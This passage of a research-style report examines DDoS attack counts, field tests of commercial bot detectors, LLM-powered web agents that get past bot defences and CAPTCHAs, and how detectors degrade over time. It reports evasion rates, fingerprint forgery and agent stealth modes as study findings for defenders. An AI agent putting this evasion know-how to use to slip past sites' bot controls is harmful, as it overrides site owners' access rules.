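The extra 100 gigabits is more than 60 times that. The advantage is smaller in practice because real customers' traffic is correlated, since many of them watch films in the evening. The attacker may also target only part of the block, but a detector needs only 2,047 counters to total the traffic to every subdivision, from single addresses to pairs, fours and so on up to the whole block.

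Conversely, Google warns that when traffic is added up too coarsely, one overloaded server can go unnoticed if its traffic looks normal for the service as a whole. Google lets customers monitor particular sites or pages separately. A provider needs to monitor both the combined traffic and its parts.

After finding the flood, the provider must still remove it. Hiesgen and colleagues describe an emergency measure in which a network discards all traffic to a block of addresses when one or more of them is under attack. In the example, this would protect the provider's link but cut off all 1,024 customers, which may be what the attacker wanted.

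Carpet bombing still makes up a small share of DDoS attacks, growing from 3.97% in the first half of 2025 to 4.54% in the first half of 2026, according to NETSCOUT's *Attacks on Demand* (2026). There were 9.1 million attacks in the later period, so 4.54% is about 2,280 a day. But NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) reports only about 830 a day at the end of 2025, up from 750 in the middle of the year. The two reports probably use different definitions, since the daily count is unlikely to have nearly tripled within months while the share grew by about half a percentage point in a year.

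Cloudflare uses the term more loosely and includes floods against many ports of a single address. A flood of 7.3 terabits per second in May 2025 took this form. Spreading traffic over ports may evade per-port counters, but a per-address counter would catch it immediately.

### Floods from household connections

Most of Aisuru's devices are in people's homes. NETSCOUT notes that they run without the privileges needed to forge a sender's address, so an internet provider can trace the traffic to a particular customer's device. The addresses are less useful to the victim. Cloudflare's early analysis found that 74% of the attacking addresses were active for two days or less. In early October 2025 the botnet became more stable, and the share of traffic from addresses seen before rose from 43% to nearly 87% in about ten days. A blocklist would have been nearly useless in September but might have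 worked quite well by the second week of October.

Residential proxies make source addresses even harder to use. NETSCOUT compared its tracking of proxy networks with its attack data and found that some proxies were taking part in floods, but its published summary does not give the share. Aisuru has a built-in proxy service that its operators can use to relay floods of web requests. Blocking a household's address may have no effect an hour later, when the proxy's customer has moved to another household.

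According to Help Net Security, defenders can look for coordination, such as many sources that contact the same site and change their rates together. This is a promising use for machine learning because no single source has to look abnormal. Internet providers can also look for devices that contact the servers running a proxy network, since these servers often keep the same addresses for weeks or months. Neither the article nor the summary includes a test of how well these methods work.

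Cloudflare's figures suggest that many attackers don't adapt to avoid detection. In the third quarter of 2025, nearly 70% of the HTTP DDoS attacks it stopped came from botnets it already knew. About 20% more came from fake or headless browsers or had suspicious attributes. But these may be the attacks that are easiest to recognise. A flood of normal-looking requests through unfamiliar household connections would be less likely to be counted.

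### Three counts that disagree

In 2026, three companies published very different changes in the number of attacks.

| Company | What it counts | Period | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Link11 | Attacks on its own network, mostly against European organisations | First half of 2026 | −42% |
| NETSCOUT | Attacks in data from providers and companies worldwide | First half of 2026 | Nearly +25% |
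| Cloudflare | Packet-level attacks that its systems stopped | Third quarter of 2026 | +208% |

Link11, a German company that filters traffic for clients in Europe, counted 42% fewer attacks in 2026 than a year earlier, according to ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026). The company attributed the fall to police action. But its 2025 count was unusually high. Link11's *Insights into stats, facts, and the current threat situation* (2025) reports 225% more attacks than in the first half of 2024. The 2026 count is therefore still about 89% higher than the count two years earlier.

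The size of NETSCOUT's reported increase in attacks is also uncertain. Help Net Security gives it as nearly a quarter, which implies about 7.4 million attacks in the first half of 2025. But NETSCOUT (2025) announced more than 8 million at the time, which would make the increase at most 14%. The company may have revised its earlier count.

Cloudflare's figure covers different months and excludes floods of web requests. Its count rose from 5.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 18.2 million a year later. New customers can't explain much of the increase, since Cloudflare already handled a large part of the web, but a few heavily attacked customers might. Yoachimik mentions a single campaign in early 2025 that accounted for 13.5 million attacks on Cloudflare and on hosting companies it protects.

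Cloudflare's attack counts also depend on how it defines an attack. Under its packet rules, an attack begins when the system installs a blocking rule and ends when no more traffic matches that rule. If an attacker changes the packets partway through and the system needs a second fingerprint, one assault may count as two attacks. Randomising packets could therefore raise the count even if the number of attackers stays the same. Cloudflare does not publish how often this happens.

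The three companies agree better on the largest attacks. Link11's *European cyber report* (2026) gives a peak of 2.3 terabits per second, 85% above the year before. It also reports 61% more total attack traffic from 42% fewer attacks, so the average attack carried nearly 2.8 times as much data. NETSCOUT found nearly 14 times as many attacks above one terabit or one billion packets per second. Cloudflare counted 805 attacks above one terabit per second in the second quarter of 2026, up from 130 in the first. These trends deserve more trust than the totals, because attacks this large are hard to miss and hard to exclude by definition.

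The companies also seem to disagree about which kind of attack is gaining share. In the first half of 2026, Cloudflare reported a shift from botnet floods to reflection, while NETSCOUT reported that attacks sent straight to the target had gained share for the third half-year in a row. But much of Cloudflare's evidence is growth in DNS query floods, in which, by its own definition, a botnet sends queries directly to DNS servers. The only clear sign of more reflection is a 580% rise in one method, which then fell 99.5% in the next quarter.

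### Why observers see different attacks

Hiesgen and colleagues used ten data sets from 2019 to mid-2023 to study disagreements of this kind. Several of the researchers work for NETSCOUT or Akamai, which gave the study access to records that outsiders rarely see.

Observers see different attacks depending on their position in the network. A network telescope is a large block of unused addresses that receives some of a victim's replies when the attacker forges random sender addresses. A honeypot is a decoy server that attackers mistake for a useful reflector. A mitigation company sees traffic on its way to its own customers. A flood from hijacked cameras using their genuine addresses, such as one from the Aisuru botnet, would reach neither the telescope nor the honeypot.

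The researchers combined the targets recorded by two telescopes and two honeypots, which gave 28.5 million pairs of date and address. Only 0.55% appeared in all four records, partly because a target could do so only if attackers had used both forged random addresses and reflection against it on the same day. Overlap between similar instruments is a fairer test of coverage. Each honeypot platform shared a little over half of its targets with the other, so even two instruments of the same kind missed many of each other's attacks. All four academic instruments together recorded 23% of the targets in the NETSCOUT sample.

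An operator's count of attacks depends as much on its threshold as on where it observes traffic. One honeypot platform counts an attack after five packets. An internet exchange, where many networks connect, counts a reflection attack only if it exceeds one gigabit per second and comes from at least ten addresses. Nearly all the attacks Cloudflare counts are smaller, so a rule like the exchange's would exclude them. Counts also differ because operators have different customers. Vercara (2026), another mitigation company, counted 2,681 attacks in all of February 2026, while Cloudflare averaged about 128,000 a day over the first half of the year.

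Hiesgen and colleagues also read 24 industry reports by 22 companies. Even the most detailed did not clearly explain how the company identified attacks, and none related the figures to overall growth in traffic or customers. Some highlighted the numbers that made attacks look worse. The researchers conclude that such reports can suggest what to investigate but should be used cautiously as evidence. Because the figures depend on how each company identifies attacks and how fast its traffic or customer base grows, a 42% fall at one company and a 208% rise at another can both be accurate.

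### What the counts leave out

Cloudflare's count leaves out floods that stayed under every threshold and floods whose packets shared no usable pattern, unless another system recorded them. In *The New Botnet Era*, a talk based on NETSCOUT's data, Meinders (2026) argues that the greatest danger now comes from small, tailored parts of an attack that take servers down while the defender watches the large flood. If he is right, the missing attacks may include some of the most effective ones. The talk's published summary does not measure how many such attacks there are.

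Mitigation also begins after the attack does. Some of Cloudflare's rules for web traffic respond when a customer's server starts returning many errors, by default 1,000 a second. By then, some visitors have failed to get a page, and a small site may go offline without ever producing that many errors. Cloudflare warns that a burst of less than a minute can cause routing problems and slow or failed connections for hours or days. The attack's recorded duration doesn't include these disruptions.

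DDoS attacks can also cause harm far from the target. NETSCOUT reports that outbound Aisuru traffic above one terabit per second, sent from infected devices inside broadband networks, made parts of providers' routers fail and disconnected uninvolved customers. This damage at the source would occur even if Cloudflare dropped all the attack traffic at its destination.

Internet providers filtered 23.12% of the attacks that NETSCOUT observed in the first half of 2026, a slightly larger share than a year earlier. They did not filter the rest, roughly seven million attacks. Many of those were probably too small to matter or met a defence that the target had bought, but nobody published how many took a site offline.

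DDoS-for-hire services advertise methods that they say bypass particular defences, with plans ranging from free trials to about $20,000 a month. Help Net Security notes that nobody has independently verified these claims. Sellers profit from exaggerating how easily their attacks get past defences, just as defence vendors profit from exaggerating how well their products stop attacks. Similar price tiers and nearly identical software suggest that a few operators supply many of these websites, so a dozen sites making the same claim may all be offering the same method.

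According to NETSCOUT, some services have added chatbots that can suggest a different approach after an attack fails. This would give a customer with no technical skill a simple way to adapt, but NETSCOUT gives no figures on whether the suggestions work.

### Takedowns and better detection

In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany shut down the control servers of four botnets, including Aisuru and its successor Kimwolf. The four had controlled more than three million devices. Link11 attributes the fall in its attack count to this operation and the July 2025 action against the pro-Russian group NoName057(16). Cloudflare suggests that the March operation may explain why attacks above one terabit fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third.

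The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. There were only 130 such attacks in the first quarter, and the big rise came after the takedown. The third-quarter figure was much lower but still almost double the first quarter's. The operators may have rebuilt quickly and then lost devices again, or other groups may have taken over the machines that the police left infected. NETSCOUT attributes much of the growth in very large attacks to the operators of Aisuru, Kimwolf and a third botnet, and to their successors. Variants of Mirai, the older software that Aisuru descends from, still accounted for 46.5% of the packet-level attack traffic that Cloudflare stopped in the third quarter.

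Link11's explanation is more plausible if the takedowns especially affected Europe. NoName057(16) targets governments, transport and banks for political reasons, so shutting it down could reduce attacks on European customers while NETSCOUT's worldwide total kept rising. NETSCOUT cites the 200 or more attacks the group claimed in July 2025 as evidence that it survived the operation, but the operation took place during that month, so the figure includes attacks from before and after it.

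Police action against DDoS-for-hire services has had little lasting effect on recorded attacks. Hiesgen and colleagues examined records of reflection attacks around two large takedowns, in December 2022 and May 2023. Some observers recorded small dips after the first and fewer did after the second, but neither takedown changed the longer trend. Earlier research had found that such services often return under a new name within months. In April 2026, a 21-country operation called PowerOFF targeted more than 75,000 users of these services and took down 53 domains. Cloudflare recorded less attack traffic afterwards, but by the third quarter it was again reporting a surge in the short, frequent attacks typical of hired services.

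Better detection could also change what attackers do. The randomised packets could be a response to filters that match patterns, and the spread over many addresses a response to filters that count traffic per address. Akamai's *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026) attributes recent change less to new methods than to greater speed, precision and value for money, which is consistent with attackers refining old techniques against defences they know. But nobody has shown that a particular improvement in detection caused a particular change in attacks. When one reflection method nearly vanished in the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare described a shift by the attackers but gave no reason for it. Better filters could explain the collapse, but so could repairs to the servers that attackers had been abusing, or the loss of a single large seller.

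Attack counts are poor evidence of whether attackers have changed, because a more sensitive detector finds more attacks. A company that halves its detection threshold may report a surge in a quarter when attackers did nothing new. Takedowns have public dates, so counts from before and after can be compared, but operators rarely announce when they change a threshold. They could separate changes in attacks from changes in detection by running last year's detector and this year's on the same stored traffic samples. If both find the same rise, the attackers have changed, but if only the newer one does, the rise comes from the detector.

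## Field tests of bot detectors with known bots

Running an old and a new detector on the same traffic shows which one flags more visitors, but not how many bots both miss. A website's log doesn't record which visitors were bots, and if the owner uses the detector's own output as labels, the bots it misses are counted as humans. If 1,000 bots visit a site and the detector recognises 550, its true detection rate is 55%, but its rate measured against its own labels is 100%.

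Very large studies can have this weakness too. Wu and colleagues compared browser fingerprints from 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites, but they relied on F5, which sells bot detection, to identify the bot requests. Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *FP-Inconsistent* that such a study can't examine the bots F5 missed. Setting up an unused site and waiting for bots doesn't solve the problem either, because the programs that find a new domain on their own are mostly indexing crawlers, such as those of search engines, which have no reason to hide.

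Researchers need to know whether a visitor is a bot before the detector classifies it. Some write their own bots, while others buy bot traffic and direct it to a honey site, a website built so that its owners know who or what is visiting.

### Bots that the researchers wrote

Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues, in *Web Runner 2049* (2020), examined 15 commercial anti-bot services. They could open accounts with four, so they installed those on their own test site and read the verdicts in the control panel. For the black-box tests, they randomly picked ten customer websites per service and inferred from each site's response whether it had blocked the bot. Writing programs to navigate all these sites took five person-months.

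The bots tried to copy 1,000 pages, to log in to an account from an unfamiliar place and browser, and to guess a password 1,000 times. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and spaced their requests seconds apart. More than 75% of the protected websites stopped the most basic bots. Bots that automated real browsers seldom used by bot operators got past the protection on up to 82% of these websites.

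The test site shows why the results varied so much. The table shows how many of 1,000 pages a bot copied before the service blocked it. The bots ran from either a university's addresses or a rented cloud server.

| Service | Common browser, university | Common browser, cloud | Seldom-automated browser, university | Seldom-automated browser, cloud |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Service 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
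| Service 3 | 1,000 | 7–23 | 1,000 | 23–24 |
| Service 4 | 0–1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Service 3 relied mostly on the address and Service 4 on the browser, so an attacker would have to change something different to evade each. Amin Azad and colleagues chose the unusual browsers because anti-bot companies share information about bots among their customers. A popular automation tool soon has a bad record with every customer, while a rare one has hardly any record. This fits Sommer and Paxson's view that machine learning is better at recognising variations of what it has seen than at recognising something new.

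Logging in with a stolen password was easier still, because it takes only two requests and leaves almost no behaviour to analyse. Even the least successful bot got into 40% to 60% of the accounts. Password guessing takes many requests, and Service 2, which never stopped a scraper, blocked every bot after five guesses with a simple limit on login attempts. But on more than half of the target websites, at least one bot made all 1,000 guesses.

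A researcher who writes the bots can change one property at a time, as in the table, but also decides how good the bots are. Amin Azad and colleagues used existing automation tools and did not keep adjusting them in response to each service's verdicts. On the customers' sites, they also couldn't tell whether a bot got through because the service failed to recognise it or because the site's owner had chosen lenient settings.

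### Traffic from twenty sellers

Venugopalan and colleagues tested bots that other people had built to pass as human. They made many versions of one honey site, each with a different random string in its address, and gave each seller of bot traffic the address of one version. They ignored requests without a valid string, which excluded people and crawlers that came across the domain, and used the string in each remaining request to identify its seller.

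The sellers advertised their traffic as real and organic on an online marketplace. Some publishers buy such traffic for impression fraud, charging advertisers for views that no person had. Venugopalan and colleagues chose this kind of fraud because the bot only has to load the page, without logging in or filling in a form, so a detector has very little behaviour to examine.

Between September and November 2023, 20 sellers of bot traffic sent 507,080 requests, which two commercial services, DataDome and BotD, each classified. DataDome caught 55.44% and BotD 47.07%, although the companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. The evasion rates were therefore 44.56% against DataDome and 52.93% against BotD. The paper's abstract swaps these two rates, but its main text agrees with the figures for individual sellers.

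| Seller | Requests | Evaded DataDome | Evaded BotD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seller 7 | 28,940 | 2.56% | 39.99% |
| Seller 16 | 4,174 | 4.48% | 0.02% |
| Seller 15 | 4,219 | 11.14% | 100% |
| Seller 1 | 121,500 | 44.01% | 71.58% |
| Seller 3 | 54,746 | 74.91% | 10.26% |
| Seller 8 | 26,335 | 80.43% | 28.9% |
| Seller 14 | 4,920 | 83.74% | 90.08% |
| Seller 20 | 382 | 97.12% | 97.12% |
| All 20 sellers | 507,080 | 44.56% | 52.93% |

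Few sellers had evasion rates near the average. Seven got more than 70% of their requests past DataDome, and another seven got less than 12% past it. Nearly a quarter of all requests came from Seller 1, so a different mix of purchases would have produced a different average. Seller 20's rate is the least reliable because it comes from only 382 requests.

The average probably understates how much bot traffic a dishonest publisher could get past a detector. He can adapt without any technical skill by placing small orders with several sellers, seeing whose visits the advertisers pay for, and buying the rest from that seller. If he settled on Seller 8, about 80% of his traffic would pass DataDome.

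DataDome and BotD missed different bots. Seller 3's bots evaded DataDome well but BotD poorly, and Seller 15's did the opposite. For each seller, the share of requests that evaded both services can't be larger than the lower of the two evasion rates. Adding up these limits over all sellers shows that at most 27.5% of requests evaded both. An operator who blocked everything that either service flagged would have caught at least 72%, well above what either caught alone. Alatawi's combined detectors hardly improved on single ones, evidently because they shared weaknesses. DataDome and BotD shared fewer, but an operator who used both would also have to accept the false positives of both.

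Venugopalan and colleagues then trained models to predict, from the browser fingerprint alone, whether a request had evaded each service. The models were about 98% accurate for BotD and 82% for DataDome. For BotD, one or two properties nearly determined whether a request evaded detection. Lowd and Meek analysed this situation, in which an attacker who sees only pass or fail can find a small change that evades detection. DataDome's verdicts depended more on combinations of properties, or on information that the fingerprint didn't contain.

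The bots got through without hiding where they came from. Public blocklists of networks covered 82.54% of the requests, many of which came from cloud providers. Lists of individual addresses covered only 15.86%, and many requests from those addresses also evaded detection. Most of the traffic thus didn't use the more expensive household connections that residential proxies offer, and around half of it still passed. Better-funded bots could presumably do at least as well.

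### Devices that could not exist

The sellers' bots altered their fingerprints, often inconsistently. Real iPhones came in 12 screen resolutions at the time, but requests from bots posing as iPhones had 83. Nine of the ten resolutions most likely to get such a request past DataDome did not exist on any real iPhone. One seller promised visitors from Europe, and 99.83% of its requests had European network addresses, but only 56% had a European browser time zone.

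Venugopalan and colleagues turned such contradictions into rules. Their program groups related properties, such as those that describe the screen, and counts how many values of one property occur with each value of another in the same group. A genuine device model has few variants, so a model with dozens probably includes fakes. The program ranks these cases first, and the researchers look through them for combinations that can't exist. A second set of rules covers changes over time, such as a returning browser that reports a different number of processor cores.

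| Share of bot requests caught | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Service alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| With rules for impossible combinations | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| With rules for changes over time | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| With both sets of rules | 76.88% | 70.86% |

The rules caught nearly half of the requests that had evaded each service. If every request had the same chance of getting through, a seller would have needed about 2.2 attempts per success against DataDome without the rules and 4.3 with them. But evasion rates varied by seller. Even with the rules, five of the twenty sellers got more than half of their requests past DataDome, and Seller 20 got more than 92% past it.

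The researchers also derived rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the remaining 20%, and detection fell by less than half a percentage point. This is weaker evidence that the rules would work on new bots if both parts contained traffic from the same sellers, since a seller's bots tend to make the same mistakes. Leaving out whole sellers, as Roy and Minu left out whole recording sessions, would show how well the rules detect unfamiliar bots.

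To measure false positives, Venugopalan and colleagues gave students at their university the address of a separate version of the site. The rules passed 96.84% of the students' 2,206 requests and wrongly flagged about 70. They suspect that some students were experimenting with software that changes the browser's declared identity. This is plausible, but it would make the students an unusual sample.

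Whether a 3.16% false positive rate is acceptable depends on how much of a site's traffic comes from bots. If half of a site's million daily requests came from bots like these, adding the rules to DataDome would catch about 107,000 more bot requests and flag 15,800 human ones. If only 1% came from bots, the rules would catch about 2,100 more and flag 31,000 human requests, or nearly 15 for each additional bot request. These figures don't include any human requests that DataDome flags on its own.

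Some privacy software also causes false alarms. The rules flagged every request from Tor, a browser that relays its traffic through other people's computers, because the IP address and time zone did not match. Safari and two popular ad blockers caused no false alarms. Brave, a browser that deliberately varies some device properties to prevent tracking, triggered only the rules that check for changes over time. Those rules raise the detection rate by less than one percentage point, so an operator with many privacy-conscious visitors might do better without them.

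Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that bots could adapt by altering their fingerprints without introducing contradictions. They expect this to be hard because a fingerprint contains so many related properties that a forger is likely to overlook one. However, the sellers in the test knew nothing about the rules, so the gain was measured before attackers could respond. Attackers who use genuine devices don't have to forge anything, but they have to pay for the devices. The researchers suggest adding hardware properties that software can't change, but these would also make it easier to track honest visitors.

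### Agents that run on language models

A web agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, reads a page and decides what to click or type. An agent can handle a page it has never seen, whereas older bots follow a script and usually fail when a page changes. Some agents run inside a person's own browser, using that person's IP address.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six LLM agents and six older tools to honey sites with different defences and to one site without any. An agent succeeded if it filled in a short form and copied a code that changed with every visit, to show that it had read the live page. Two of the agents, both running on the user's own machine, got past every defence, including two combinations of four defences each. A site's published rules for crawlers stopped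 none of the agents.

A bot that gets past a defence may still be distinguishable from a person. For each visit, the researchers recorded the network address and its provider, the browser fingerprint, and data from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A browser opens a TLS connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and this list differs between programs. The researchers then used a random forest to classify each visit as coming from a person or from a specific tool.

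| Evidence the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Encryption settings | 45.4% |
| Network address and provider | 59.6% |
| Address and encryption settings | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| All three layers | 99.3% |

The combination helps because different signals identify different agents. Agents that run on a company's servers often have distinctive addresses or encryption settings, but those that run on the user's own computer have the same ones as the user, so only the browser fingerprint distinguishes them from the user.

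Some agents offer a mode meant to hide them, but it often made them easier to detect. One agent's hidden mode changed browser properties in ways that made them inconsistent with each other, the same mistake the traffic sellers made in 2023. Another agent's hidden mode sent visits from data-centre IP addresses with a poor reputation, while its ordinary mode used household connections.

The 99.3% is still closer to a benchmark score than to a forecast for a busy website. It is based on 1,370 fingerprints, with repeated visits by the same tools in the training and test data. The human visitors were the researchers themselves, using two Linux computers and two browsers, so the result doesn't show how often the model would misclassify people with different equipment as bots. The model also relied on some incidental settings, such as one company's agent always having the same unusual screen size,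 which the company could quickly change. Fayolle and colleagues report that several tools changed noticeably during their four months of measurements.

The design in *FP-Agent* (2026) handles human visitors better. It gives each visitor, agent or human participant, a separate version of the site at its own random address and rejects all other requests. The site records visitors' behaviour on the page and their browser fingerprints. Fayolle and colleagues cite work by Wang and others suggesting that behaviour separates agents from people more reliably than fingerprints do, although behavioural data takes longer to collect.

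*Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify the language model behind a visitor already known to be an agent, using only its actions. This could help site owners who want to treat models differently, but it doesn't separate agents from people. A railway, for example, may accept an agent that buys a ticket for a customer but object to one that copies its fares. One commercial agent in Fayolle and colleagues' test already signed its requests, so a site could recognise it without a machine-learning detector.

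All of these agents were products people use for ordinary errands. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an agent built specifically to evade detection reached the page in 89% of cases on a third-party benchmark, 12 percentage points more than the best published alternative.

### Visits without a disguise

The honey-site studies tested a handful of detectors in depth. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) tested more broadly, visiting the front pages of the 10,000 most popular websites with undisguised automated browsers. They ran Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window, for a total of 40,000 visits. All visits came from a German data centre in late February and early March 2026.

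Of the sites tested, 15.2% explicitly refused Chromium running without a window (headless), compared with about 7% for each of the other three set-ups. Much of the difference came from Chromium's headers, which identify it as headless. The researchers revisited 798 sites that had refused only headless Chromium, this time with headers that matched the visible version. Of the 784 that responded, 590 now delivered the page. So about three quarters of these refusals depended on headers, which the visitor controls, and the rest depended on something else.

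At least 46% of the sites that the researchers could analyse checked for some property found only in automated browsers, but far fewer refused such browsers when they ran with a visible window. Whether a site refused automated browsers depended more on the company that delivers its pages than on its popularity. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 37% refused at least one of the four set-ups, compared with 26% behind Akamai and 5% on Google's network.

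These rates measure blocking, not detection, and provide little evidence about resistance to evasion. A site that let the browser in may have recognised it and judged one visit to the front page harmless. Gundelach and colleagues also couldn't count sites that served a robot different content, and using a data-centre address probably increased the number of refusals. Only the header experiment resembles evasion, and it tested the simplest change possible.

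In September 2025, DataDome reported that only 2.8% of more than 16,900 websites were fully protected against its test bots (DataDome, 2025). According to DataDome's *Key Findings 2025 Global Bot Security Report* (2025), popular vendors' tools detected between 6% and 42% of the bots. DataDome sells a competing product and chose the bots itself. Its figures also don't separate sites where the detector failed from sites where the owner had not switched blocking on.

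### How far the results carry over

Venugopalan and colleagues tested only two services. Amin Azad and colleagues withheld the names of the services they tested, so readers cannot match the results to a product on sale. The services in both studies have also had years to change. Fayolle and colleagues left the CAPTCHAs they tested on their default settings. Customers who tune a service to their own site may get better detection, and Service 2, which stopped no scrapers, might have stopped some with a stricter limit on requests. Stricter settings would also have flagged more people, but a test that uses only bots cannot measure that effect.

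A honey site is also an unusual place to test a detector. It has no regular customers, so a system that learns what is normal for each site has nothing to learn from. It sells nothing, so a detector can't use purchases to tell shoppers from scrapers. On a version that receives only bots, precision is always 100%, so the researchers needed a separate address for students.

Bought traffic isn't typical of bots, so the test could overstate or understate how well the detectors work on other bots. The sellers' bots only had to load a page, which makes them harder to catch than a scraper that fetches thousands of pages or a program that tries stolen passwords. But their cheap addresses and careless forgeries made them easier to catch than a well-funded attacker's bots would be. As far as anyone knows, the sellers had not adapted to DataDome or BotD specifically, so the test measured how well each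 seller's general disguise worked. To measure adaptation to a single detector, researchers would have to tell the sellers which requests had failed and buy from them again.

### CAPTCHAs as a fallback

When a detector is unsure, an operator can show the visitor a CAPTCHA, a test that people should pass and programs should fail. Venugopalan and colleagues recommend this for people their rules wrongly flag, with a cookie that stores the result so that they don't have to take the test on every page.

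Getting a bot past a CAPTCHA costs little. *From Doubt to Confidence*, an article about fraudulent answers to online surveys, reports that by 2014 software could read distorted letters better than people could. In one later experiment, a program solved more than 70.8% of picture puzzles. Some businesses solve CAPTCHAs for others, using both software and human workers. According to the article, these services advertised success rates of 90% to 100% in 2023, at about $0.50 to $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Those rates are sellers' claims, but if the true rates were half as high, the price per solved CAPTCHA would only double.

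Fayolle and colleagues tested two kinds of CAPTCHA on their honey sites. The first scores visitors in the background, without asking them to do anything. It stopped the basic scripts but none of the three ordinary browser automation tools. It also stopped several agents in their hidden modes, probably because those modes introduced contradictions. The second requires visitors to click a verification button. It stopped all the older tools and three of the six agents. The other three each solved it with at least one language model. One of them failed with a different model because it found the right spot on the page but couldn't carry out the click, a limitation that may be temporary.

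The researchers also combined the second CAPTCHA with three other free defences, but the combination let through the same agents as the CAPTCHA alone. One of the three defences makes the visitor's computer solve a small calculation before the page loads. This keeps out simple scripts that can't run a site's code, but an agent with a real browser does the calculation and gets through.

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, which advises social scientists, lists CAPTCHAs among the defences against a middle level of threat. For the next level up, it suggests measures such as limiting how often someone can take part. It warns that no defence is perfect, but argues that combining several can make automation costly.

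At the 2023 prices, a CAPTCHA works as a small fee, and its effect depends on what each request is worth to the attacker. Suppose a publisher earns $2 per thousand fake ad views. If every fake visitor had to pass a CAPTCHA, solving them would cost $0.50 to $5 per thousand, which is between a quarter of the publisher's income and more than all of it. A scraper copying a million pages, with one CAPTCHA per hundred pages, would need 10,000 solutions and pay $5 to $50 in total. The site's owner could raise that cost a hundredfold by requiring a CAPTCHA on every page, but customers would have to solve them too.

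## How detectors age and what updating them costs

Venugopalan and colleagues bought their bot traffic in 2023, and both bots and ordinary visitors have changed since. Concept drift is change in traffic over time that makes a trained detector less accurate. Three things can change, where x is a visitor's features and y is whether the visitor is a bot. New phone models alter P(x), the frequency of each set of features. A new botnet alters P(y), the proportion of visitors that are bots. The most damaging change is in P(y | x), the probability that a visitor with given features is a bot, because the rule the detector learned is then wrong.

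Ordinary people can now unintentionally produce signals that once suggested a program. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the examples of a company founder whose browser summarises the news for him, a fan who automates a ticket purchase, and firms that route employees' traffic through security proxies.

Attackers change their traffic too, but they concentrate on the features that get them caught. Ordinary drift can leave those features unchanged, and retraining on recent traffic may be enough to correct for it because legitimate users don't react to the new model. Attackers respond to retraining by changing their traffic again. An operator who sees accuracy fall often can't tell whether drift or attackers caused it.

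### Tests on traffic from 2011 to 2021

To measure drift, researchers train a detector on traffic from one period and test it on traffic from a later one. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) uses an archive that saved 15 minutes of traffic a day from a cable between Japan and the United States. The researchers took about three million flows from each of January 2011, 2016 and 2021 and computed the same kinds of features as in CIC-IDS2017. The table shows the AUC for a random forest and for a neural network that combines pattern-finding layers with layers that read a sequence in both directions.

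| Training data | Test data | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-IDS2017 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2011 | 2011 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 2016 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2011 | 2021 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

After ten years, the forest was only slightly better than guessing, while the neural network kept much more of its accuracy. Training on 2021 traffic restored both scores to about 0.9. Adding earlier traffic to the 2021 data improved the network marginally at best, and training on all three years lowered its score.

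Age alone can't explain the forest's decline. When Schraven and colleagues trained it on 2016 traffic, it scored 0.55 on 2021 traffic, worse than one trained on data five years older. (Their text gives the training year as 2021, apparently by mistake.) One possible reason is that they rescaled each feature by its smallest and largest values. If they did this separately for each year, which they don't make clear, one very large flow would shrink all the other values in that year's sample, and a forest trained on another year would apply the wrong thresholds.

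The base rate also changed. With accuracy A, precision P and detection rate R, the share of flows labelled malicious is

b = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

The forest's published scores give 72% for 2011, 56% for 2016 and 74% for 2021. They also imply that the forest trained and tested on 2021 data wrongly flagged about a third of the flows labelled benign. Retraining restored the forest's AUC but did not make the forest usable for blocking traffic.

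Those high shares come partly from the labels, which other detectors produced. Four detection methods, each with three settings, raised alarms on the recordings, and a program grouped overlapping alarms and accepted or rejected each group. Schraven and colleagues counted every flow in any group as malicious, even if the program had rejected the group, and flows without an alarm as benign. The scores therefore measure agreement with older detectors, and some of the apparent drift may come from how those detectors handled newer traffic.

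*Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020) reports that denial-of-service traffic on the cable spiked in 2011 and 2012 and that ordinary web traffic fell sharply at the end of 2017. It cautions that the cable may not resemble most other networks. The samples are also five years apart, so they can't show whether a detector needs retraining every month or every hour.

The same-year scores may be too high because the researchers split each month's flows 80 to 20 without keeping the test flows later than the training flows. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that scores fall substantially in studies that keep the data in time order. They also describe how future information can leak into a test, for example when a researcher calculates a feature's average from the whole dataset or uses a model that reads flows that would not yet have arrived on a live network. To avoid this, researchers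 have to calculate everything the detector uses from past traffic only.

### Where a live detector gets its labels

Laboratory datasets come with labels, as in the experiment with daily retraining, but the operator of a live website has to find labels for new traffic, and every source of them is incomplete.

| Source | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost none | Miss bots that break no rule |
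| Challenge results | Seconds | Count bots that solve challenges as people |
| Staff who examine visits | Hours or days | Cover few visits and make mistakes |
| Complaints and refunded payments | Days or weeks | Cover only abuse that somebody notices |
| Bots that the operator runs | None | Resemble real attackers only as far as the operator can imitate them |

The detector's own verdicts can't replace missing labels, because people it wrongly blocks rarely get a chance to prove they are human. A model retrained on those verdicts repeats the old model's mistakes, and the added examples reinforce them.

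A remedy is to challenge a small random sample of visitors regardless of their score. Suppose a detector lets through a million requests a day and 31% of them come from bots. Challenging one in a thousand would inconvenience about 690 people and, if every bot failed, would estimate the bots' share to within about three percentage points. Some bots solve challenges, so the estimate is a minimum.

### Detectors that learn from an attacker's traffic

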